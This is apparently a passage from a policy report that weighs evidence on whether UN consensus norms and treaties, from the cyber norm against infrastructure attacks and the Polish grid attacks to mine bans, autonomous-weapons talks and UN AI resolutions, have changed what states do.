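The norm against damaging critical infrastructure, norm (f) on the 2015 list, is the easiest of the cyber norms to test because a successful attack is hard to hide. The best recent case is from Poland, where on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson.

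The attackers had been inside the large plant's network for a long time. When they tried to launch a program that destroys data, security software blocked it. At the wind and solar farms, they damaged the controllers that grid operators use to run substations remotely, though the farms kept producing power. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes another attack that month, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attack shut down a steam turbine, but the operators reacted quickly and nobody lost heating.

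Investigators at first disagreed about which Russian agency was responsible. CERT Polska traced the servers and routers to a group that The Hacker News (2026) links to Centre 16 of Russia's security service, the FSB. The security company ESET had named a different group, Sandworm, which Western governments associate with Russian military intelligence. On 13 July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally blamed Centre 16, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026).

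Sandworm had attacked Ukraine's grid ten years earlier, cutting power to more than 230,000 people, according to ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026). That was in December 2015, the month the General Assembly endorsed the norms. The hackers must have begun preparing before then, and there was already fighting in eastern Ukraine, so the attack is weak evidence of whether the norms work. The Polish case is a much better test because Russia had had ten years to adjust to the norm, the two countries were not at war, and the targets supplied civilians in winter.

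In July 2022 Iran attacked Albanian government networks and disrupted public services. This third case is harder to classify because norm (f) covers such networks only if they count as critical infrastructure. Each state decides for itself what counts, and Albania says these networks do.

The Polish attacks are strong evidence that the norm did not restrain Russia on this occasion. Security software and alert operators limited the damage. But one breach cannot show that the norm never restrains anyone.

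Peacetime cyberattacks have not yet caused long, deadly blackouts. The norm could be the reason, but such attacks are also difficult, the victim might retaliate, and a government may prefer to save its access for a war. Joshi (2026), in *Why the old approach to cyberattacks no longer works*, argues that attackers increasingly seek hidden footholds they can activate later, and notes that American authorities have warned of this. Outside observers cannot tell a government that is waiting from one that is complying. Bogaciov (2026), in *Going on the offensive*, written for an industry coalition, reports that a growing number of governments are moving from defensive to offensive cyber strategies. An offensive strategy need not target power grids, but one would not expect this shift if restraint were spreading.

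### Counting incidents

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project with German and Danish government funding, publishes monthly counts of cyber operations. Its *Cyber Conflict Briefing April 2023* (2024) lists 63 operations, compared with a monthly average of 48. *Cyber Conflict Briefing May 2024*, by Bund, Zettl-Schabath and Müller (2024), lists 73, compared with an average of 69.

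In March 2023, the project started to record all cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Its analysts named that change as the main reason for the jump in spring 2023 and a partial reason for the higher level a year later. Because the new rule enlarged the category that norm (f) covers, the counts before and after it are not comparable. The average intensity of operations, which the project also scores, rose only slightly, from 2.7 to 2.83.

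A more consistent counting method would still miss incidents that victims never discover or choose not to reveal. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article, public accusations skew the visible record of cyber conflict. The total could also rise even if a norm works, because the number of capable attackers and connected machines has grown.

### What governments report about themselves

In 2021, the first open-ended group recommended that states survey their own efforts to carry out the norms (UNIDIR, 2026). UNIDIR offers a questionnaire for this, in which governments list the measures they have taken and the gaps that remain. Governments can choose whether to publish their answers, and Pawlak found that only Czechia had published theirs by July 2026.

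Australia, Britain, Canada, Russia and South Korea have also published papers connecting their domestic measures to particular norms. Russia's inclusion, a few months after the attacks in Poland, suggests that such papers are a poor guide to how a state treats its neighbours' networks. More governments have explained how they think the law applies, but Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37.

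Pawlak looked for evidence in EU law and policy instead and identified 55 measures that match the norms. For instance, every member state must have a team that responds to cyber incidents, and important organizations in 18 sectors must report serious ones. But Pawlak counted any measure that served a norm's aims, whatever the reason for adopting it, and few of the measures mention the norms. The European Commission proposed the first version of the law on response teams in 2013, two years before the norms existed. Many of the measures therefore probably match the norms without having been adopted because of them.

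Pawlak also found that the EU had put duties to act into practice more readily than duties of restraint. This is partly because restraint leaves less evidence, and partly because the study covers only EU-level measures, and the EU can regulate power companies but does not command its members' military hackers.

The best evidence that the norms have had influence is in documents that would make no sense without them. In February 2025, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a checklist for carrying out the norms, and the African Union is preparing guidelines. These are still texts rather than actions, but officials who use them may do something new as a result.

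### Do accusers cite the norms?

Norms could also work by embarrassing states that break them, if other governments cited the norms when condemning them. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, examined 164 public accusations against other states: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. General references to the norms had become more common since 2018, but the four governments identified a particular norm that the accused had disregarded only once, in 2022, when the United States cited the norm on critical infrastructure against Iran over the attack on Albania.

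The EU has come close to doing the same, but without specifying which norms it meant. It described several operations as contradicting the norms, including the one against the KA-SAT satellite network, which it attributed to Russia. It also said the attack on Albania "goes against agreed norms of responsible state behaviour".

Rupp and Paulus suggest that governments are vague in this way because a precise line may invite operations that stop just short of it. But norm (f) covers only operations that breach a state's international obligations, so accusers need to identify such a breach to show that anyone has broken the norm. None of the 164 accusations identified a specific breach of international law.

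The accusations probably don't change much. James Lewis, an American cyber policy expert quoted by OODA Loop (2024), said, "You know it's them, and they know you're not going to do anything". *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025), however, argues that repeated accusations can gradually establish what counts as unacceptable. Its evidence, a set of accusations from 2000 to 2023 and a case study of Albania, concerns how accusers behave and doesn't establish whether attackers respond.

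In the Polish case, the EU adopted its largest package of cyber sanctions so far alongside its statement in July 2026, according to EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service. The norms may have made this easier by giving the 27 member governments a shared standard to cite, since they can jointly accuse another state only if all of them agree. But the EU could have imposed sanctions for sabotage without any UN norm. In September, RUSI's *Testing Europe's Resolve*, a commentary from a British defence institute, still rated cyberattacks as the most credible Russian threat to Europe's energy supply that winter.

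### Blinding lasers: a ban on something armies could do without

The 1995 laser protocol appears to have a much better record. There has been no confirmed public case since then of an army using a purpose-built blinding laser in battle, but armies might not have used one even without the protocol.

The protocol may not have changed what states do, because such lasers have little military value, as the Pentagon itself acknowledged. If every army reasoned this way, they all complied with the protocol but would have done the same without it, like the second state in the example at the start.

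However, at least one army, the US Army, was about to buy the weapons. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted lasers in October 1995, which is the clearest change of conduct in the record of these forums. But the cancellation followed from Defense Secretary Perry's new policy and came before delegates had adopted the text, so credit belongs mainly to the campaigners and legislators behind that policy. The approaching conference may also deserve some credit, because it gave them a date to work towards.

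The United States had no treaty duty under the protocol for more than 13 years, until it joined in 2009. It is not known to have fielded a blinding laser in that period, which again suggests that its own policy and weak demand explain the restraint. The protocol could still make a reversal harder, because a new defence secretary can withdraw a predecessor's policy with a signature, while leaving a treaty takes longer and attracts attention.

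The ban does not cover temporary effects, and armies have kept lasers that dazzle. In February 2023 the Philippine Coast Guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding some of its crew with a military-grade laser, which China denied. The ban may be why designers keep such devices below the power that destroys eyesight. That would be a real effect, but it would be hard for outsiders to observe.

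### Autonomous weapons in use during the talks

Armies have used weapons described as autonomous without waiting for the CCW group to agree on a definition. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. The campaign wants a treaty, which gives it a reason to apply the term broadly. Earlier, in 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that systems including the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating forces in 2020. The panel described the Kargu-2 as able to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that a drone had chosen its own target.

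Whether a weapon fits the characterization of September 2026 depends on whether a person or the weapon chose the target, which is hard to establish afterwards. The wreckage may look the same whether a drone found a tank on its own or steered itself into one that its pilot had picked out before jamming cut the radio link.

AI-assisted targeting, in which software suggests targets and people decide whether to strike them, is separate from the use of autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots mentions reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza, but it lists these apart from autonomous weapons. Such cases are not evidence that a weapon selected and engaged a target by itself, though there is good reason to worry about how carefully people check the software's suggestions.

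Even conclusive proof of an autonomous attack would not show that a government had ignored an agreed rule. Until September 2026, the group had agreed on little more than that states must not use weapons incapable of complying with humanitarian law, and most autonomous weapons are capable of complying. The talks did not prompt the best-known national restraint, since the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive in 2012, a year before CCW parties decided to discuss the subject. Twelve years of talks did not keep the technology out of war. They may have delayed its arrival, but there is no evidence that they did.

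### From 15% to 74% online

The share of people using the internet rose from just over 15% in 2005, the year of the Tunis summit, to 74% in 2025, according to the UN General Assembly resolution that concluded the latest review. Governments applauded this growth since the summit, but its timing does not show that the summit caused it.

Internet use was already growing fast before the Tunis summit. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that it was about 7% in 2000, which means it roughly doubled in the five years before the summit. Afterwards it rose by about three percentage points a year. New technologies often spread slowly at first, then faster as they get cheaper and more people have a reason to use them.

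The more obvious causes are mobile networks and cheap phones. More than 93% of the world's people now live within reach of a 4G network, and 82% of those aged ten and over own a mobile phone. Companies built most of these networks because they expected customers, and governments helped by selling licences and allowing competition. The summit ordered none of this and had hardly any money to contribute.

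Any effect of the summit should be easiest to see in the places that companies had least reason to serve, but internet use there is still low. About 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 94% in high-income ones, and the share is 58% in rural areas, compared with almost 85% in cities. These gaps don't prove that the summit had no effect, since poor countries started further behind and might have done worse without it. Many people with 4G coverage also don't use the internet, which suggests that cost, a lack of skills or a lack of content in their language keeps them offline. The action lines that many governments drew on for their national strategies cover these subjects, but nobody has shown how many people came online as a result.

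### Ranking the evidence

The table orders the cases by how strong the evidence is that a consensus text, or the talks behind it, changed what states do, though none of the evidence is strong.

| Case | Best evidence of an effect | Main rival explanation | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blinding lasers | A cancelled US programme and no confirmed use | Armies had little need for the weapon | Procurement files, and legal reviews of lasers that dazzle |
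| 2. Cyber norms that call for action | Regional checklists based on the norms | Governments wanted better security anyway | Internal papers giving the reasons for each new measure |
| 3. WSIS and connectivity | National strategies that drew on the action lines | Cheaper phones and networks | Internet use before and after each strategy, compared across similar countries |
| 4. The norm against damaging infrastructure | No public case of a cancelled operation; the Polish attacks count against it | Difficulty, fear of retaliation, or waiting for a war | Records of proposed operations that governments rejected, with reasons |
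| 5. Autonomous weapons | None so far | No agreed rule demanded much change before September 2026 | Weapon logs showing who or what chose each target, and military orders from before and after the report |

The third and fourth places could be swapped. A national strategy is only weak evidence that the summit connected anyone, but there is no evidence that norm (f) led to restraint, though it may have done so in secret. Researchers could start the WSIS comparison now, since the International Telecommunication Union already publishes figures by country. Archives may release the files on lasers as they age. Records of abandoned cyber operations will probably stay closed the longest, because they would reveal which foreign networks a government had been able to enter.

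## What happens when states vote or negotiate elsewhere?

When a state blocks consensus, other governments can outvote it, usually by taking the text to the General Assembly, or they can write a treaty that binds only the states that join. The two options overlap in practice, because a state that loses a vote on a treaty can still refuse to join it.

| Agreement | How states adopted it | Members | Important absentees |
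|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa treaty on anti-personnel mines, 1997 | No vote, though a two-thirds vote was possible | 161, after five withdrawals | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
| Oslo treaty on cluster munitions, 2008 | No vote, though a two-thirds vote was possible | Just over 110, after one withdrawal | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Ukraine |
| Telecommunication regulations, 2012 | Split after a vote of 77 to 33 on one passage | 89 signed at the conference and 55 did not | United States, EU members, Japan |
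| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions | More than 110, including China | United States, Russia, India |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | 122 to 1, with 1 abstention | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states, all of NATO |
| Cybercrime convention, 2024 | No vote, after talks with a two-thirds fallback | More than 70 signed in 2025; 40 must ratify | United States did not sign at the opening |

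### Weapons bans without the largest holders

The CCW's amended mines protocol of May 1996 left anti-personnel mines legal. That October, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a meeting in Ottawa by inviting governments back to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. They negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes. Under consensus it could have blocked any treaty that lacked these changes, but the other governments refused them, and 122 states signed that December without the United States. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, though they can ask for more time to clear them.

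Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. Britain had hoped to keep some types of its cluster munitions but gave them up during the conference. The ban's supporters had to compromise even though the main holders were absent. To keep the support of America's allies, they let members take part in joint operations with states that still use the weapons.

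By 1 December 2025, 166 countries had joined the mine ban, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine, a member that is at war, told the UN in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. In March 2025, Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty.

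The five governments that left the mine ban cited the growing military danger from Russia, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). Russia never joined the treaty, as Euronews' *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty* notes. So when an important state stays out, a treaty can lose much more coverage than that state alone would have added, because its neighbours feel unsafe remaining members. At the members' meeting that December, 93 states backed statements warning that the departures undermine the ban, according to Transcend Media Service's *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States* (2025), but they had no way to stop the withdrawals.

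The five states that left the stricter treaty still belong to the CCW's 1996 protocol, which was adopted by consensus. The protocol is weaker because it restricts these mines without banning them, but its limits still apply to them.

### Outvoting three states, and outvoting the owners

Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty on 28 March 2013. Five days later, the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with the same three states voting against it.

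The vote overcame three vetoes, but the treaty kept the compromises that delegates seeking consensus had made to keep the text acceptable to the United States, Russia, China and India. A member must refuse a sale if it knows that the weapons would be used for genocide or certain war crimes. If it sees only a risk of serious violations, it must refuse when that risk is "overriding", a high threshold that many delegations had wanted to lower. The United States signed, but President Trump disowned the signature in 2019. Russia and India never signed. China, which had abstained in the vote, joined in 2020.

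The concessions to the United States therefore did not persuade it to join. They may still have helped persuade other exporters that did join, such as Britain, France and Germany.

The nuclear ban treaty was a more extreme case. The Conference on Disarmament, a consensus body in Geneva, had not produced a treaty since the 1990s. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations under its own voting rules. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all of their allies stayed away. The Netherlands attended and cast the only vote against the finished treaty in July 2017.

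The treaty has been in force since 2021, which puts it at the top of the ladder of outputs. But it covers none of the world's nuclear warheads, and it required little change from most of its members, which had already promised in an older treaty never to acquire such weapons. Its supporters expected nuclear-armed states to stay out, but hoped to make nuclear weapons less respectable over time, as earlier treaties had done with mines. No nuclear-armed state is known to have given up a weapon because of it.

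### Two votes about networks

In December 2012, governments met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. The head of the International Telecommunication Union, which ran the conference, had promised that they would decide by consensus. The United States and its allies were already unhappy with new articles on spam and network security, and with a non-binding resolution on the internet. On the second-to-last day, Iran called for a vote on a passage in the preamble about states' right of access to telecommunication services. It passed 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions.

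The United States announced that it would not sign, and others followed. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did. Some states have since accepted the 2012 regulations, while others remain under the 1988 ones. Two later expert groups could not agree whether to write a new version. The split probably did little practical harm because telephone and internet companies mostly deal with one another through commercial contracts.

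The cybercrime talks also began with a divisive vote. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to approve Russia's proposal to start them. The United States and the EU opposed it. Brazil then persuaded the Assembly to require a two-thirds majority for the negotiating committee's substantive decisions, and to let the committee vote on them only after it had exhausted its efforts to reach consensus. These rules protected the Western minority, which stayed and negotiated.

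In the committee's final session, in August 2024, Iran asked for votes to delete several human rights safeguards. The committee voted 102 to 23, with 26 abstentions, to keep a safeguard that ruled out reading the convention as permission to suppress human rights. Under a strict consensus rule, Iran could have made deleting it a condition of agreeing to the treaty. After losing, Iran let the committee approve the text, and the General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote that December. Human rights groups and technology companies still thought the safeguards were too weak, because the convention lets governments seek one another's help in collecting electronic evidence on any crime that carries a sentence of four years or more.

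Who lost matters more than the two-thirds threshold in explaining why the Dubai vote split the members and the cybercrime vote did not. The winning side in Dubai had 70% of the votes cast for or against, so it would have met that threshold too. But the losers there included governments whose companies carried much of the world's traffic, and they could keep using the old rules. In the cybercrime talks, Iran and 22 others lost a vote on a treaty that most of them wanted for other reasons.

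### Depth multiplied by coverage

In the five-state example, consensus could produce a rule with a strictness of 2, while the more ambitious states could leave and adopt one with a strictness of 6. One rough way to compare them is to multiply each rule's depth (here, its strictness) by its coverage, which is the share of the relevant activity under the jurisdiction of the states it binds.

A rule's score is its depth multiplied by the share of activity it covers, not the share of countries. A consensus rule of depth 2 that covers everyone scores 2.0. An opt-in rule of depth 6 scores 2.4 if its members carry out 40% of the activity, and 1.5 if they carry out 25%. The two rules score the same when the opt-in members carry out one third of the activity. If State 1 carries out 80% of the activity, a strict rule among the other four states covers only 20% and scores 1.2.

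The calculation assumes that outsiders carry on exactly as before: the treaty does not make them more restrained, and they do not offset the gain by doing more of what members have given up. It also assumes that members comply and that each step in strictness is worth as much as the last. Small changes to these assumptions move the break-even point a long way:

| Change to the basic case | Coverage at which the opt-in rule breaks even |
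|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Outsiders move to a strictness of 1 | 20% |
| Outsiders offset a quarter of the members' gain | 44% |
| Outsiders offset half of the members' gain | 67% |
| The rule works only between pairs of members | 58% |
| The consensus rule reaches only 80% of the activity | 27% |
| Consensus produces a rule of 1 instead of 2 | 17% |

The row on pairs applies to treaties about cooperation. A government can use the cybercrime convention to obtain evidence from abroad only if both countries have joined. If states with 40% of the activity join, and contacts are spread evenly, only 16% of cross-border cases involve two members. Coverage therefore has to be much higher before leaving the consensus forum is worthwhile. This doesn't apply to arms bans, because a country that destroys its mines has removed them whether or not its neighbour does the same.

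### What outsiders actually did

The mine ban offers the best evidence that an opt-in treaty can influence states that stay out. In 2014, and again in 2022, the United States adopted a policy of not using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, and both times presented it as bringing American practice closer to the treaty. This is better evidence than if the United States had simply refrained from using mines, because the policy would have made little sense without the treaty. Campaigners estimate that states outside the treaty held about 160 million of these mines in 1999 and have held fewer than 50 million in recent years.

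The treaty did not cause all of this. Some of the states that held mines in 1999 later joined, old mines expire, and the CCW's consensus protocol gave China and Russia a separate reason to get rid of mines that did not meet its standards. The United States had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. Its restraint was also easy to reverse. President Trump cancelled the first policy in 2020, and in November 2024 President Biden approved sending mines to Ukraine despite the second.

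Cluster munitions followed a similar course. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016, citing fewer orders and the political climate. But Russia has used them heavily in Ukraine since 2022, Ukraine has used them too, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023. The treaties seem to have influenced states that hadn't joined them mostly when those states had little need for the weapons.

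Offsetting is a bigger problem for the Arms Trade Treaty than for the mine ban. If a member refuses to sell missiles to an abusive government, a non-member can sell them instead, and two non-members, the United States and Russia, account for about half of the world's exports of major weapons. This has hardly happened with mines, because legal international trade in them nearly disappeared after 1997. The withdrawals from the mine ban are a different kind of offset, in which an outsider's conduct persuades members to take up the weapon again. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Lithuania and Finland were preparing to produce mines.

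The calculation also leaves out who chooses to join. States tend to join treaties that require little change from them, so a rule with a nominal depth of 6 may have a much lower depth for its actual members. The nuclear ban is the clearest example. The mine ban did better because many of its members had mines to give up, and they have destroyed more than 55 million from their stockpiles.

### The Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons

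Since 2023, the General Assembly has voted every year on a resolution about autonomous weapons, which Austria has led. Its disarmament committee votes first, usually in late October or early November:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A UN report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York, open to all states |
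| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the CCW group's elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | An advance to negotiations in the CCW |

The full Assembly later adopted the first three resolutions by similar margins: 152 to 4, 166 to 3 and 164 to 6. The 2026 figures come from *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The five states that voted against that year were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The most important change in four years was the United States' move to opposition, since it had supported the first resolution in 2023.

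Austrian ambassador Kmentt (2026) argued in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini Symposium* that the resolutions set out "clear expectations" for the Geneva talks, and thought a united call could give them the push they needed. The vote of 29 October 2026 tested this almost immediately. Three weeks later, Russia and the United States, two of the five states in the minority, kept a treaty mandate out of the CCW's decision.

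The 163 votes also overstate how many governments were ready to break with the CCW. The resolution asked for negotiations on "an instrument" in the CCW, where the objectors have a veto. It did not specify a treaty, so a state could vote for it and still prefer voluntary guidelines. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument in August, but only about 70 had said by then that they would negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

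The Assembly could open talks on autonomous weapons by vote, as it did with 113 votes for the nuclear ban and 79 for cybercrime. The preamble in the United Nations copy of the CCW notes that the Assembly may examine whether to broaden the convention's prohibitions and restrictions. The sponsors have so far sent the subject back to Geneva, probably because many of their 163 supporters would not vote to move it elsewhere.

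### What Article 8 allows

The CCW also lets a majority of its parties have a conference called on new rules. Under Article 8, any party can propose an amendment or an additional protocol on a category of weapons that the existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, then asks all the parties whether to hold a conference, and must convene one promptly if a majority agrees. That majority must include at least eighteen parties, according to the wording printed in the East German law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1984). The CCW now has 128 parties, so a majority is 65.

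Only parties to the CCW can take full part in a conference on amendments, while other states attend as observers. If the conference is on an additional protocol, all states can take full part, including the more than 60 UN members that have not joined the CCW.

A majority can convene such a conference, but it might have to win a legal argument before the conference could adopt a protocol, because Article 8 is less clear about how the conference decides. The conference may "agree" on a protocol, which states are to adopt "in the same manner as this Convention". States adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so Russia could argue that one objection is enough to block a protocol too. Supporters could reply that the phrase only refers to adoption at an international conference. The general law of treaties lets such a conference adopt a text by two thirds of the states present and voting,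 unless the same majority chooses another rule. Nobody appears to have tested the point, because no majority has yet used this route for a new protocol.

A protocol adopted this way would still bind only the states that consented to it, and it would enter into force six months after 20 had done so. The United States and Russia could ignore it, as they could any separate treaty. The protocol's main advantage is that it would belong to a convention both have joined, which gives supporters a natural place to persuade them to join it later.

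The proposal may not have enough votes. In September, seventy CCW parties were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, only five more than a majority. If six of them declined to act against the objectors, the proposal would fail. The original statement behind that count, as Automated Decision Research quotes it, expressed readiness to move towards negotiations "within the CCW". Some governments probably signed it because they understood this to mean by consensus. But governments that never endorsed the text might still agree to a conference. Campaigners at the November meeting recorded 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

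### Since November 2026

Campaigners were ready for the failure. In August, Stop Killer Robots had recommended using Article 8 if the November conference could not agree on a negotiating mandate, and said the choice of forum mattered less than getting started. After the 2025 committee vote, it had also urged states to begin talks immediately "with all those who are willing to do so". On the day the conference ended, Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would now have to go elsewhere.

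No government appears to have formally launched a separate process by early December. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, expects the decision to depend on what the CCW group achieves in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the majority has the political will to act. In an interview for *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Rauf said that the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to leave. He also pointed out that the November conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The organizers of a separate conference could settle both in advance and invite only governments that accept them.

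Threats to leave have become less credible with repetition. After the Review Conference of 2021 failed, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots announced new hope for treaty talks in 2022, but none began. In March 2026 the chair of the CCW group, Robert in den Bosch, warned that some countries might pursue a separate treaty if the parties could not agree, as Le Poidevin reported. Russia and the United States still refused a treaty mandate that November, so the risk evidently did not worry them enough to accept one.

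Some states are well placed to lead a separate process. The seven that led the November push for a one-year deadline had already proposed in October that the CCW hold 25 days of negotiations on a protocol in 2027, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Three of them, Austria, Ireland and Mexico, had also helped lead the campaigns for the cluster munitions and nuclear ban treaties. The seven also have a draft to start from. SIPRI (2025) advised every state that wants an instrument to build on the CCW group's rolling text, whatever forum it prefers. Outside the CCW, they would not have to use the version that lost its safeguards in September.

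Coverage is the harder problem. Nobody publishes figures on the use of autonomous weapons, but military spending is a rough proxy. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel accounted for about 59% of world military spending in 2024. If every other country joined a treaty of depth 6, it would cover 41% of spending and score about 2.5, compared with 2 for a consensus rule. If Britain, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, South Korea, Poland and Turkey also stayed out, coverage would fall to 29% and the score to about 1.7.

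That comparison is generous to consensus, because the CCW parties have not produced a rule of depth 2. Their September report adds little to what existing law already requires of armed forces. If its depth were 0.5, a treaty of depth 6 would match it at about 8% coverage. But a treaty limited to states with no plans for autonomous weapons would not really have a depth of 6, and spending is a poor guide to who is using them now. Ukraine spends less than Britain, yet campaigners cite it as a place where these weapons have already reached the battlefield. It is also at war with a country that would not join the treaty, which is the situation that led five states to leave the mine ban.

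## What has the UN agreed on artificial intelligence itself?

The General Assembly can outvote an objector, but on AI it has usually preferred not to. It adopted its two main AI resolutions of 2024 without a vote, as it did the Global Digital Compact that September and the 2025 resolution that set up two new AI bodies. In February 2026 it did vote, on who should serve on one of those bodies, and the United States lost 117 to 2.

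### Two resolutions from two rivals

The United States led the first resolution, 78/265, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored it. The resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and encourages governments to have systems tested for risks before deployment. In its strongest sentence, the Assembly calls on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" or that pose undue risks to those rights. The first condition is circular in the same way as the 2023 conclusion on autonomous weapons. The second goes a little further, though each government decides which risks are undue.

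China led the second resolution, 78/311, adopted on 1 July 2024 with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. It calls for help with training, infrastructure and technology so that poorer countries can use AI. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. China could cite that passage against American limits on exports of advanced chips, and the United States could accept it because nobody had defined what counted as discrimination.

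Both resolutions are voluntary, and neither required its sponsor or the sponsor's rival to give anything up. On severe risks, the American text mentions accidents and threats from malicious actors but not the possibility of people losing control of an AI system. Both also exclude military AI. In December 2024, the Assembly put a separate resolution on military AI, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, to a vote. Russia and North Korea voted against it.

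Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. Russia tried at the last moment to add a sentence against UN interference in domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo proposed that the UN General Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. It then adopted the package without a vote. In a forum that can decide only by consensus, Russia could have held up the package until others accepted its sentence.

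The Compact's AI section calls for a "risk-based" approach and for ideas on voluntary funding to build AI skills in poorer countries. Its most concrete commitments were to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but it left nearly all the details to later talks.

### What the drafts of 2025 lost

Those talks took until August 2025, and governments narrowed both bodies over successive drafts. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) came first, on 28 February. A first full draft followed in March, and the International Chamber of Commerce reproduced the draft's operative paragraphs with its own comments (ICC, 2025). The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), is much like the text the UN General Assembly adopted,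 *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| Subject | February and March | June and July | Adopted on 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's task | Assessments, "horizon scanning", early warnings, research on gaps in capacity | Synthesis and analysis of existing research | Same as June and July |
| Policy recommendations | Neither granted nor excluded | Reports must be "non-prescriptive" | Reports must be "non-prescriptive" |
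| Panel's members | 20 experts named by the Secretary-General and 40 advisers elected by the Assembly | One panel of 40, appointed by the Assembly | One panel of 40, with at most two members per nationality or affiliation |
| Military AI | No exclusion in the February paper | At first only a remark about the Compact, by July a full exclusion | Full exclusion |
| Political result | Co-chairs' summary of each Dialogue | A resolution on AI governance, then a negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |
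| Conflicts of interest | Candidates must disclose them | At first only encouraged, then compulsory | Compulsory, and members must keep disclosures up to date |

The military exclusion became stricter with each version. In the second revision, the preamble only described the Compact as dealing with the non-military domain. In the third, a United Nations draft from June, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI, which might still have let the Panel comment on military uses in passing. In the fourth, both bodies' activities were "limited to the non-military domain". Governments can easily apply that limit to a drone, but not to a general-purpose model that both armies and hospitals use.

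Nobody had expressly given the Panel the power to recommend policy, so the word "non-prescriptive" only ruled out a power the Panel might have assumed. The loss of early warnings looks more serious in the text, but the negotiators kept a clause allowing the Panel to issue thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", which proved important.

Plans for a political outcome became more ambitious, then less so. In June, the plan was for governments to adopt a resolution on AI governance before reviewing the Compact in September 2027. The fourth revision, dated 17 July, replaced this with "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration". Under the adopted text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead hold consultations "to agree on common understandings" as an input to the review. Consultations can also produce an agreed text, but a government that dislikes their direction can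 more easily treat them as an exchange of views.

The drafts don't show who asked for which change. ICC had wanted the Panel to summarize existing science instead of conducting new research, and got that. It also supported non-binding outcomes so that the Dialogue would not be "drawn into negotiations over wording of text".

### A vote on forty names

UN General Assembly records show that the Panel resolution passed without a vote. On the same day, according to the United Nations, the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, which passed with 114 in favour. The United States was evidently willing to vote alone that day, but it did not force a vote on the Panel.

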